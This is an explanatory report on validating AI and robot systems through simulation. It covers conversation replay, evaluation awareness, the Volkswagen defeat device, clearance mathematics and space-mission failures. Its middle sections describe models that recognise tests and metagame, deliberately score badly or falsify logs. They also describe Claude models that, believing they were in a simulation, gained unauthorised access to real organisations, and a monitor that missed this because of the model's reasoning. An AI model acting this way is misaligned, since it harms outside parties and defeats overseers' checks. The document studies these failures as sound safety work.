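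After seeing the results, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes that had both favoured their method. The corrections weakened the evidence that replay predicts rates better than the challenging prompts do, and the researchers say readers should no longer treat that result as confirmatory. To their credit, they published the forecasts from each stage.

The comparison also relies on the grader, because the same model labels the simulated and the real replies. If it misses a subtle kind of deception in both, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is higher than either figure. For some kinds of misbehaviour, the grader reads the tested model's written reasoning as well as its answer. Williams and colleagues warn that this will work less well if future models reveal less of their intentions in that reasoning.

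Replaying old conversations can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Replaying more of the dangerous conversations and correcting for the imbalance could help, as it does for simulated traffic, but the old conversations may not contain the situation that causes the failure.

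### Was the replay wrong, or had the conversations changed?

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model for different things. It can also be wrong because the replay does not reproduce the real service, for example because a web search returns something different. To separate these causes, the team waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it replay its own conversations. Let *F* be the original forecast, *R* the rate in this second replay and *A* the rate observed in service. Then

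*F*/*A* = (*F*/*R*) × (*R*/*A*)

*F* and *R* use the same model and replay set-up, so *F*/*R* measures the effect of using older conversations. *R* and *A* use conversations from the same period, so *R*/*A* measures the error in the set-up.

Suppose the observed rate is 40, the second replay gives 10 and the forecast was 20. The set-up cut the rate to a quarter of the observed value, and using older conversations then doubled it. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is half the observed rate. A developer who saw only that final error would underestimate the error caused by the set-up.

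For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from differences between the set-up and the real service. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, which they say they have since fixed. This is plausible, but the paper contains no later ChatGPT forecast to confirm it.

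The second replay needs conversations with the new model, so it can't be run before release. Before then, a developer could run the same check on the current model, whose real rates are already known. For GPT-5.2, for example, the simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000, while the observed rate was 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was also too low, at 36.5 against an observed 63.4.

Old conversations caused smaller errors in this study, but the four releases were fairly similar products. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, people will ask for things that appear in no earlier conversation. The typical rate varied more over a single model's release than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

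### Simulating the tools

Replay is harder for an agent that edits files and sends network requests, because its next step depends on the state of other software, which may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased agent act on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff with GPT-5.4 and replayed them with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 also played the tools. To make its responses more realistic, the researchers gave it four kinds of help:

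- the original session, so that a repeated command could return the same result or fail in the same way
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside connection
- a searchable collection of past commands and responses
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

The researchers then showed a judge, again GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of each session and asked which was real. Without the extra help, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing.

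This is a large improvement, but a judge's inability to tell the two apart doesn't prove they are equivalent. The simulator and the judge were the same model, so the judge may have missed errors that a programmer would notice. Even a realistic response could be wrong in a way that matters. If the simulated tool reports that a deletion failed when it would really have succeeded, the session may look ordinary, but the test will miss the lost files.

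A more direct check is to compare the rates of misbehaviour in simulation and in real use. OpenAI says that when GPT-5.4 replayed sessions from its own internal use, its rates of misbehaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The paper also forecasts rates for GPT-5.5, but it doesn't compare them with that model's later behaviour.

The simulation is also likely to be least accurate when a new agent does something unexpected, because the original session helps only while the new agent acts much as the old one did. If GPT-5.5 tries a command that GPT-5.4 never used, the simulator has to rely on its other sources or guess, and an unfamiliar command may be what a safety test needs to examine.

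### What can outsiders check?

Other researchers can repeat much of the work on τ-bench because the benchmark is public and they can recruit their own participants. However, companies withdraw old models. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic had retired it in October 2025.

OpenAI's results are harder to verify, because its own staff designed the method, ran it and measured the outcomes on private conversations. Outsiders can compare the published results with the registered forecasts, but they can't recalculate the real rates.

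Researchers without access to a company's private data can replay public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free use of ChatGPT. Both work at OpenAI, so they could compare the results with the company's private data. For five OpenAI models, the rates of misaligned behavior from WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, on a scale that spans several orders of magnitude.

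WildChat gives less accurate estimates than recent private conversations do. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's data. Some errors are much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of their estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so an estimate of 10 per 100,000 could correspond to a real rate of 1 or 100 per 100,000.

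The errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks as for other kinds. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so they are of little use for testing an agent. An outside auditor could use them to look for common problems in a chatbot, but would need records from a similar service or the developer's data to assess an agent that changes bookings.

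### A simulated shop and a real one

A small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office shows what a simulated customer might leave out. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, makes Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending business, according to IntuitionLabs. In mid-2025, Andon Labs helped Anthropic try something similar with real goods. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month.

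According to Anthropic, the shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent chose products, set prices and managed the stock. It could search the web and send emails, and Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves at its request. The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that employees talked the agent into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, well below cost. At one point the agent claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

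A simulated business could include customers like these, but only if its designers expected people to treat bargaining with the shopkeeper as a game. If simulated customers only bought or declined each product at the posted price, a model could do well without having to refuse a discount. If the test scored only the final bank balance, the claim about the blazer would not change the score unless it affected sales.

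The real shop was a free-form experiment, not a paired trial, so its losses can't show how far Vending-Bench's scores are from reality. The employees may also have been harder on the agent than ordinary shoppers, since they worked for the company that made it and knew the shop was an experiment.

Anthropic later upgraded the model and added a second AI agent as its manager. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder. Both changes happened in the same phase, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how much the better model contributed.

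To compare the simulation with reality, Andon Labs would need to run the same model in both settings with the same money, stock and instructions. It would also need more than one real shop, because a single group of colleagues who often ask for discounts could determine the result.

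## What if the system can tell a test from real use, or confuses them?

A system that recognises tests can pass every one and still misbehave in use, so its passes may prove very little. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example. A system that mistakes real use for a test may do things it would otherwise refuse. This second problem came to light in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that models told they were in a simulation had attacked real organisations.

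### The cars that recognised the laboratory

Regulators used to measure a car's exhaust only in a laboratory, with the car's wheels on rollers and a driver following a published pattern of speeds. Every car followed the same pattern, which made results comparable but also made the test easy to recognise.

In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken with portable equipment while driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit when tested on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road as well, so the limit was achievable.

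Volkswagen blamed technical faults and began a recall in December 2014 to update the software. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found that their road emissions were still too high. It also ran one part of the laboratory test repeatedly, and emissions rose as the run went on. In September 2015, while regulators were unwilling to approve its next diesel models, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained software to defeat the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that this software used the steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise the official test, and ran the full emissions controls only during that test. On the road, emissions could reach 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

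More standard tests would not have exposed this, however many cars passed. The road measurements exposed it because they compared the same cars in both settings, much as a paired trial does.

The European Union had begun work on a road test before the scandal. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a test of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads as well as the laboratory test. Because traffic and weather vary, the rules at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel car instead of 80. The EU later reduced the factor to 1.43. A car's software can still detect the laboratory test, but the manufacturer gains little from this if the car also has to run its emissions controls in ordinary driving.

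Volkswagen's engineers wrote their detection software on purpose. A system that learns from data can come to treat tests differently without anyone intending it.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that somebody is testing it. The term covers three things that need separate measurements:

- *Detection*: the model can tell a test from real use when someone asks it.
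- *Statement*: the model says, unprompted, that it is probably in a test. This usually happens in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.
- *Changed conduct*: the model behaves differently because it has recognised the test.

A test result is misleading only if the model behaves differently because it has detected the test. What the model says is not a reliable sign of this, since it can detect a test without mentioning it, or mention the test and still behave as it otherwise would.

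Williams and colleagues measured detection and statement in the OpenAI study that forecast misbehaviour by replaying real conversations. GPT-5.2 produced all the answers. To measure detection, the researchers showed each complete conversation to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it was real use or a test. To measure statement, they had another copy search the original model's reasoning for remarks about being in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also looked for any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

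| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Said it was an alignment test | Reasoned about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (repairing software) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
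| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The model correctly classified between 98.9% and 100% of each kind of conventional test. It seemed to rely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

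The tests for cheating show why a model's silence is poor evidence that it is unaware of being tested. GPT-5.2 could identify all of them as tests when asked, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. However, the copy that did the classifying saw the whole conversation and was asked directly, while the copy doing the task had neither advantage. The figures near 100% therefore measure what GPT-5.2 can detect, not what it notices while working.

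### What recognition could do to a clean record

Suppose the worst, that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Let *t* be the share of tests that it takes for tests, *r* the share of real uses that it takes for tests, and *m* its rate of misbehaviour when it takes a situation to be real. Then

rate in tests = (1 − *t*) × *m*

rate in real use = (1 − *r*) × *m*

If the model recognises 99% of tests (*t*) and mistakes 5% of real uses for tests (*r*), its real failure rate is 95 times its failure rate in tests (0.95/0.01). By the rule of three, 10,000 independent tests without a failure put the rate in tests below 3 in 10,000, but the real rate could still be nearly 3%. If the model recognises every test, the passes put no limit on the real rate.

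Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations, so the two rates in the formula are nearly equal. But a developer who wants to know whether a model would sabotage a power station is unlikely to find such a situation in past conversations, and a model can more easily recognise an invented one as a test.

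### Does awareness change what a model does?

In earlier work, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's o3 model occasionally wrote that a task looked like an alignment test, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced where such reasoning came from. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as whether hidden checks will run after the model submits its work. The term is broader than evaluation awareness, because a model can reason about who is monitoring it without deciding whether it is in a test.

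The researchers examined o3 during a stage of training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, because in one scenario metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

The incentive in the scenario mattered more. In one version, the model learned that scoring above a certain level would block its release, and it reasoned more about being in a test as training went on. The researchers saw no such increase when they reversed the rule so that scoring below the level would block release.

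Metagaming had no consistent relation to conduct. The figures below compare o3 late in that stage of training with the version OpenAI released.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the apparent success in the logs came from the model learning to behave well for good reasons or learning to stop writing down its metagaming. A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what the tester wants. It might conclude that it will score best by following every instruction, including harmful ones it should refuse. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model behave worse in a test than in real use, as well as better.

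Researchers can check more directly whether a system's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour by removing that awareness and repeating the test. Anthropic tried this in 2025 for the system card (the safety report published with a model) of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity linked to recognising a test, and misbehaviour increased in some of the tests. Suppressing these patterns may also disrupt other processing in the model, so the increase is better evidence that awareness has an effect than of how large the effect is.

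METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI, also treated the question as unsettled when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. METR agreed that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but it considered several of the supporting claims weak and recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Real use provides evidence because recognising tests does not help a model hide misbehaviour outside them.

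### Models that took real organisations for part of a test

Developers often measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a piece of information hidden on another machine. The model's task is to attack, and the same attack can be a crime outside the exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes such exercises in which each model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises, had noticed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents, across six runs, in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

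In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. The first search had missed a set of runs with internet access, so Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

| Model | Runs | What its reasoning concluded | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The target was real, and in at least some runs also part of the exercise | No |
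| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The internet it had reached was simulated | No |
| Internal research model | 1 | At first that the internet was a replica, later that the target was a real company | Yes, after it had gained access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The targets belonged to the exercise | No, though it repeatedly tried to abandon the task |

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that if the internet were real, its next step would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, though that date was correct. The internet was real, and the model's actions affected 15 real systems.

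In July Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped by itself when it recognised a real target. This would fit with more advanced models behaving better, but Anthropic warned that these were isolated incidents and "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". The models were given different exercises and saw different evidence. Dividing the six runs by the total of 141,006 wouldn't give a useful failure rate either, because the total includes many runs in which the model may never have encountered a real system.

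Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), welcomed the disclosure but was concerned that nobody seemed to have monitored the tests as they ran.

### Did the models believe what they wrote?

Anthropic's first account relied largely on what the models said. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about their setting. In September Anthropic withdrew part of that account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements. It now also faulted the models themselves for recklessness and for biased reasoning that favoured whatever allowed the task to continue.

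The researchers tested this by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run, one piece at a time. These copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as signs of the real internet. So it could recognise the evidence but seldom did once it had committed to a plan.

They then restarted the run shortly before a harmful step and changed the model's input. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. An unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

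Opus 4.7's mistake was instead about what it had permission to do. When the researchers interrupted its run with questions, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system. Further evidence that the company was real did not change its conduct. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it engaged with the system from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. To behave safely, Opus 4.7 therefore needed a correct belief about its permissions as well as about the setting.

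The reruns also weaken the most reassuring result from July. When researchers restarted the internal model at the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions:

1 − 0.945<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.68

If a model that fails to stop once is likely to fail again, the attack could continue much longer. Anthropic does not know whether failures repeat in this way.

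In the longer reruns of these experiments, another Claude model made up the outside systems' responses, and each rerun began with a record of earlier actions that may have encouraged the tested model to continue. Comparisons between versions of the same rerun are therefore more reliable than the absolute percentages.

A false conclusion in the model's reasoning can also mislead the software that monitors it. Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 record, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the reasoning made the activity look permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer that relies on such a monitor as a second safeguard needs to check that it doesn't fail for the same reason as the model.

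### What independent reviewers have been able to see

Most of this analysis comes from the company that built the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to records and staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR employees had received access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

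Two later METR publications do not report the results of that investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from an internal Anthropic report, under older terms that let the company veto publication. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and say Anthropic made no redactions. METR's 5 November report covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the investigation of the incidents.

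The fourth incident also shows how much a clean record depends on somebody looking for problems. The early version of Opus 4.6 attacked an outside system in January, but nobody found out until August. In March, METR took reassurance from the model's weeks of public use. The attack happened in a test before release, so METR's statement about public use may still be right. But the absence of known incidents is weaker evidence if a serious one can go unnoticed for seven months.

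### When safe conduct depends on the right belief

Recognising tests can make a model look safer than it is. Confusing real use with a test has a different effect on a clearance, because the model may behave well whenever it knows that its actions are real and still cause harm when it gets this wrong. Let *h* be the rate of harmful actions when the model takes a situation to be simulated, and *r*, as before, the share of real situations that it takes to be tests. If it never causes harm when it recognises that a situation is real, then

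rate of harm in real use = *r* × *h*

Suppose a model acts harmfully in half of the situations it believes are simulated (*h* = 1/2) and mistakes one real situation in 1,000 for a simulation (*r* = 1/1,000). It would then cause harm through this mistake in one real situation in 2,000. A simulated test can help to estimate *h*, but it can't measure *r* directly, because a model that concludes it is in a simulation during the test is correct.

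Anthropic had this problem when it tested newer models. It ran 150 trials of simulated exercises that the model could solve only by going beyond the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they had said that the environment was simulated. In a real environment they might have stopped, or they might have wrongly concluded that it was simulated too. Anthropic says the absolute rates are uncertain, partly because the test software was designed to provoke misbehaviour.

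Training may make a model more likely to mistake real use for a test. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards concluding that it is in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training runs, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website or program was not real. It was right about that, but a model that learns this excuse in training may also use it when they are real.

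A developer could reduce the dependence on *r* by requiring the model to respect the same limits whether or not it thinks the setting is real. This is hard to apply to a hacking exercise, where the model has to attack something, but the instructions can name the permitted targets. In July Anthropic thought this would probably have prevented the incidents. Its later experiments only partly support the idea. A reminder to interact only with the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

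Letting the model end a task it can't complete may also help. The internal research model's problems began when its assigned target shut down. In reruns, the researchers told the model it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, and it did so every time within four turns of losing the target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to end its task after losing its target, but the command did not work.

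## Which differences between simulation and reality invalidate a clearance?

A difference between simulation and reality invalidates a clearance if correcting it could reverse the decision. Every simulator is wrong about something, so an assessor has to compare the size and direction of each error with the margin by which the system passed. Suppose a warehouse operator requires its robot to stop at least 50 cm short of a person, and the simulated robot stops 90 cm short. The clearance stands if real stops end at most 20 cm closer to the person than simulated ones, but not if they can end 60 cm closer, because the robot could then stop only 30 cm away.

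Simulation errors can be large enough to reverse a clearance decision. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compared a driverless car's behavior in the same scenarios in simulation and on a track. In one scenario, the car kept a minimum distance of 5.85 m in simulation but only 1.94 m on the track. It would pass a 1.5 m rule in both settings, but would pass a 2 m rule only in simulation. Repeated track runs of another scenario gave minimum distances from 3 to 14 m, so a single real run is not enough to measure the error. The simulator was still useful for finding failures, since five of the eight track runs based on simulated failures were unsafe, including one collision.

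### Errors that do not change the decision

An error that is the same for every system does not change their ranking. Most errors vary between systems, so the top robot's lead must be larger than those errors could produce. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that if each predicted score is within ε of the true one, a margin of more than 2ε guarantees the right choice. In the worst case, the simulator underrates the better robot by ε and overrates the other by ε, which shifts the gap between them by 2ε. If errors can reach 4 points, the lead must exceed 8 points, so a 10-point lead is safe and a 6-point lead is not.

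When clearance depends on a pass mark, the direction of the simulator's error matters. If the simulator always underestimates how well a robot will perform, the only mistake it can cause is the rejection of a robot that deserved clearance. That wastes time and money, but it is safe as long as whatever does the job in the meantime is also safe.

A simulator that underrates policies can still rank them wrongly if it underrates some more than others. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two learned video models on eight robot policies, using a conventional simulator in place of reality. One video model ranked all eight correctly, with errors of up to 7 points. The other gave the three best policies success rates of about 67%, 69% and 67%, compared with 79%, 82% and 85% in the conventional simulator. An operator using that model with a pass mark of 75% would reject all three, and one using it to choose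 the best policy would miss the one that succeeded 85% of the time.

The opposite error, overstating a policy's success, is worse for clearance. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that the existing video models it tested sometimes showed a completed task after a failed grasp. Their scores were most inflated for the worst policies. On the line fitted to their results, a policy that really succeeded 10% of the time would score about 18%, while one that succeeded 90% of the time would score about 91%.

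### A limit on the real failure rate

For rare failures, the operator can split the real failure rate into two parts. In a paired trial, a real failure either coincides with a simulated failure or happens where the simulation passes. The first part cannot be larger than the simulated failure rate, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate at which reality fails where simulation passes

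The last term is the share of all paired trials in which the simulator gives false confidence, and only real trials can put a limit on it.

Suppose the operator will accept a failure rate of at most 1%. By the rule of three, 1,000 simulated runs without a failure put the simulated failure rate below 0.3%. This leaves 0.7% for cases where the robot passes in simulation but fails in reality. To show that these cases are rare enough, the operator needs 3/0.007, or about 429, paired trials in which none occur. But each pair includes a real trial, and 300 real trials without a failure would have been enough to meet the 1% limit without any simulator.

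The result from the simulator is also less certain. Each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the operator can be only 90% confident that both hold. To be 95% confident, the operator could set each limit at 97.5% confidence. The 1,000 simulated runs would then show only that the simulated rate is below about 0.37%, and the number of pairs needed would rise to about 585. Even if more simulated runs brought the limit on the simulated rate almost to zero, the operator would still need about 300 pairs, the same as without simulation.

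For a single decision about a rare failure, simulation saves no real trials. It saves them when one set of pairs supports several decisions. If the operator clears five versions of the software separately, it needs 1,500 clean real trials. If the 0.7% limit from the first version also applies to the other four, it needs 429 pairs in total, plus 1,000 simulated runs for each version.

### What justifies carrying validation over?

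An operator that uses paired simulated and real trials of an old version to clear a new one assumes that the new version will fail in reality after passing in simulation no more often than the old one did. Those pairs contain no trials of the new version, so the operator has to justify this assumption from what it knows about the causes of failure.

Extending a clearance to new conditions is best justified when they lie between measured ones and the same physics applies, as with a half-full bin. A test in different physical conditions is much weaker evidence. The European Space Agency (ESA) cancelled a high-altitude drop test of the parachute for Schiaparelli, a lander that crashed on Mars in 2016. According to ESA's inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016* (2017), the test would not have revealed the problem because it would have taken place below the speed of sound. The parachute opened at about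 Mach 2, and the unsteady forces on it grow steeply above Mach 1.4.

Learned simulators may become inaccurate after even small changes to a scene. *WorldFailBench* (2026) describes a video model that kept predicting high success rates after someone moved a basket far enough for the policy to start failing. Across seven video models, predicting success rates accurately did not guarantee that a model would show where or how a policy failed. An operator could check for such errors by moving the basket in steps, in both simulation and reality, until the robot fails.

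A new version of the policy can invalidate the clearance if it leads the robot into new situations. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a model predicts a policy's results well if it is accurate in the states that policy visits. A version that turns corners faster may visit unfamiliar states even if one that only grips the bin more firmly does not. The operator can compare the speeds, angles and distances in the new version's simulated runs with those in the old pairs. It can also run new pairs, though 30 clean ones would only show that false confidence affects fewer than 10% of trials.

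A method from Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, avoids relying on the simulator's accuracy. Developers train the new version in simulation but test it on real data collected with the current, safe version. The data count more where the new version would have been more likely to take the same action:

weight = chance that the new version takes the action / chance that the current version takes it

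Suppose that when a person is near, the current robot slows down 20% of the time and the new version would slow down 60% of the time. Each real case in which the current robot slowed down then gets a weight of 0.6/0.2, or 3, and each case in which it kept its speed gets a weight of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The weighted average of the recorded harm estimates how much harm the new version would do, before it has acted in the real world. The guarantee holds even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator produces worse candidates, so developers need more real data or have to reject more versions.

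The guarantee holds only if the first version is safe, developers did not use the test data to train or choose the new version, and the real setting stays the same. "Safe" here means that the average harm, by a chosen measure, stays below a limit. The new version must also behave much like the current one, because the weights multiply over a run. A weight of 1.05 at each of 100 steps multiplies to about 131, and one such run could largely determine the average. If the current robot never takes a certain action, its data contain no evidence about that action.

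Tangri and Calliess also address the risk from repeated decisions. If a developer tests 20 unsafe versions independently, each with a 5% chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. In the simplest form of their method, the developer sets a limit on the total chance of passing any unsafe version, such as 5%, and assigns half of it to the first test, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on. These shares never add up to more than the limit, however many versions are tested.

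### How small errors accumulate

A simulator can be almost exactly right about each step and still be wrong about a long run. Suppose that in every situation its probabilities for what happens next overlap with the real ones by at least 99.9%. The outcomes after *t* steps can then differ by at most

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>*t*</sup>

This is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. A robot that chooses 50 actions a second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. Over that time, the chance of a fall in reality could be up to 63 percentage points higher than in the simulator.

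*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves this limit and gives an example that reaches it exactly. In the robot's case, the simulated robot would never fall, while the real one would have a 0.1% chance of falling at every step and couldn't get up. After 1,000 steps, 63% of real robots would be on the floor.

This is a worst case because every error pushes the outcome in the same direction and nothing corrects it. Many real systems do correct small errors. If the robot's foot lands a centimetre too far to the left, its balance controller may recover within a few steps. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a limit for errors that the system shrinks or enlarges as it runs. If each step multiplies an existing error by at most *K*, the total after *n* steps is at most

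one-step error × (1 + *K* + *K*² + … + *K*<sup>*n*−1</sup>)

With *K* = 0.9, the total error never exceeds ten times the one-step error, but with *K* = 1.05 it could reach about 2,600 times the one-step error after 100 steps.

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found that learned simulators of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, enlarged small errors when trained to predict only one step ahead and reduced them when trained on eight or more of their own successive predictions. In another comparison, a simulator that always received the true previous state during training was slightly more accurate one step ahead than one trained on its own predictions, but its error was twice as large after 100 steps. A developer should therefore measure a simulator's error over runs as long as those in the clearance test.

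### Six gaps that can reverse a decision

The gaps most likely to invalidate a clearance are those that can turn a simulated pass into a real failure:

| Gap | Example | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing situation | No oil on the simulated floor | Compare the simulated scenes with incident records and observations of the real site |
| Fault without its side effects | Boeing's 737 MAX test, which left out the false sensor reading and its alerts | Cause the fault at its source, on real equipment if possible |
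| People who react differently | Simulated customers who supply every detail at once | Have people repeat a sample of the runs |
| Recognition of the test | Volkswagen's diesel cars | Measure the same behaviour in ordinary use |
| Exploitation of simulator errors | Robots that slid along simulated walls | Run the policy in a different simulator and on the real machine |
| Change after testing | A Moon lander with a new landing site | List the assumptions that the change affects and repeat the tests that relied on them |

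Checks with people have the same limits as any small sample. If 30 staff members all step back from the robot, the operator can conclude only that fewer than 10% of similar people would do something else. The staff may also behave differently after working beside the robot for a month.

### Space missions with gaps in their simulations

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996. FlightGlobal's *What went wrong* says the rocket carried the older Ariane 4's navigation units to save money. Engineers ran simulations but did not test the real units under Ariane 5 flight conditions. One software function in these units was useful only before lift-off but kept running afterwards, and it failed on the new rocket's faster path. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* says the simulations left this function out. The inquiry recommended full closed-loop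 tests with realistic inputs and as much real equipment as possible. Such a test could have revealed the fault even if no one had suspected that function.

Schiaparelli's engineers had simulated its landing many times under randomly varied conditions. The parachute opened at a speed within the predicted range, but the lander then swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The parachute model had left out changes in the canopy's area at supersonic speeds, and ESA found that these changes alone could explain the swinging. More random runs with the same model could not have corrected the omission. NASA's more detailed simulator, which investigators used after the crash, produced many cases of swinging beyond the sensor's range.

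The engineers had also misjudged how long the sensor's warning flag would last when the sensor reached its limit. While the flag was on, the software kept adding rotation to its estimate of the lander's orientation. The team expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted longer, and the software calculated an altitude below ground. ESA's inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds. Nobody had measured the flag's duration when accepting the sensor. A ground test that drove the real sensor past its limit would have revealed the mistake.

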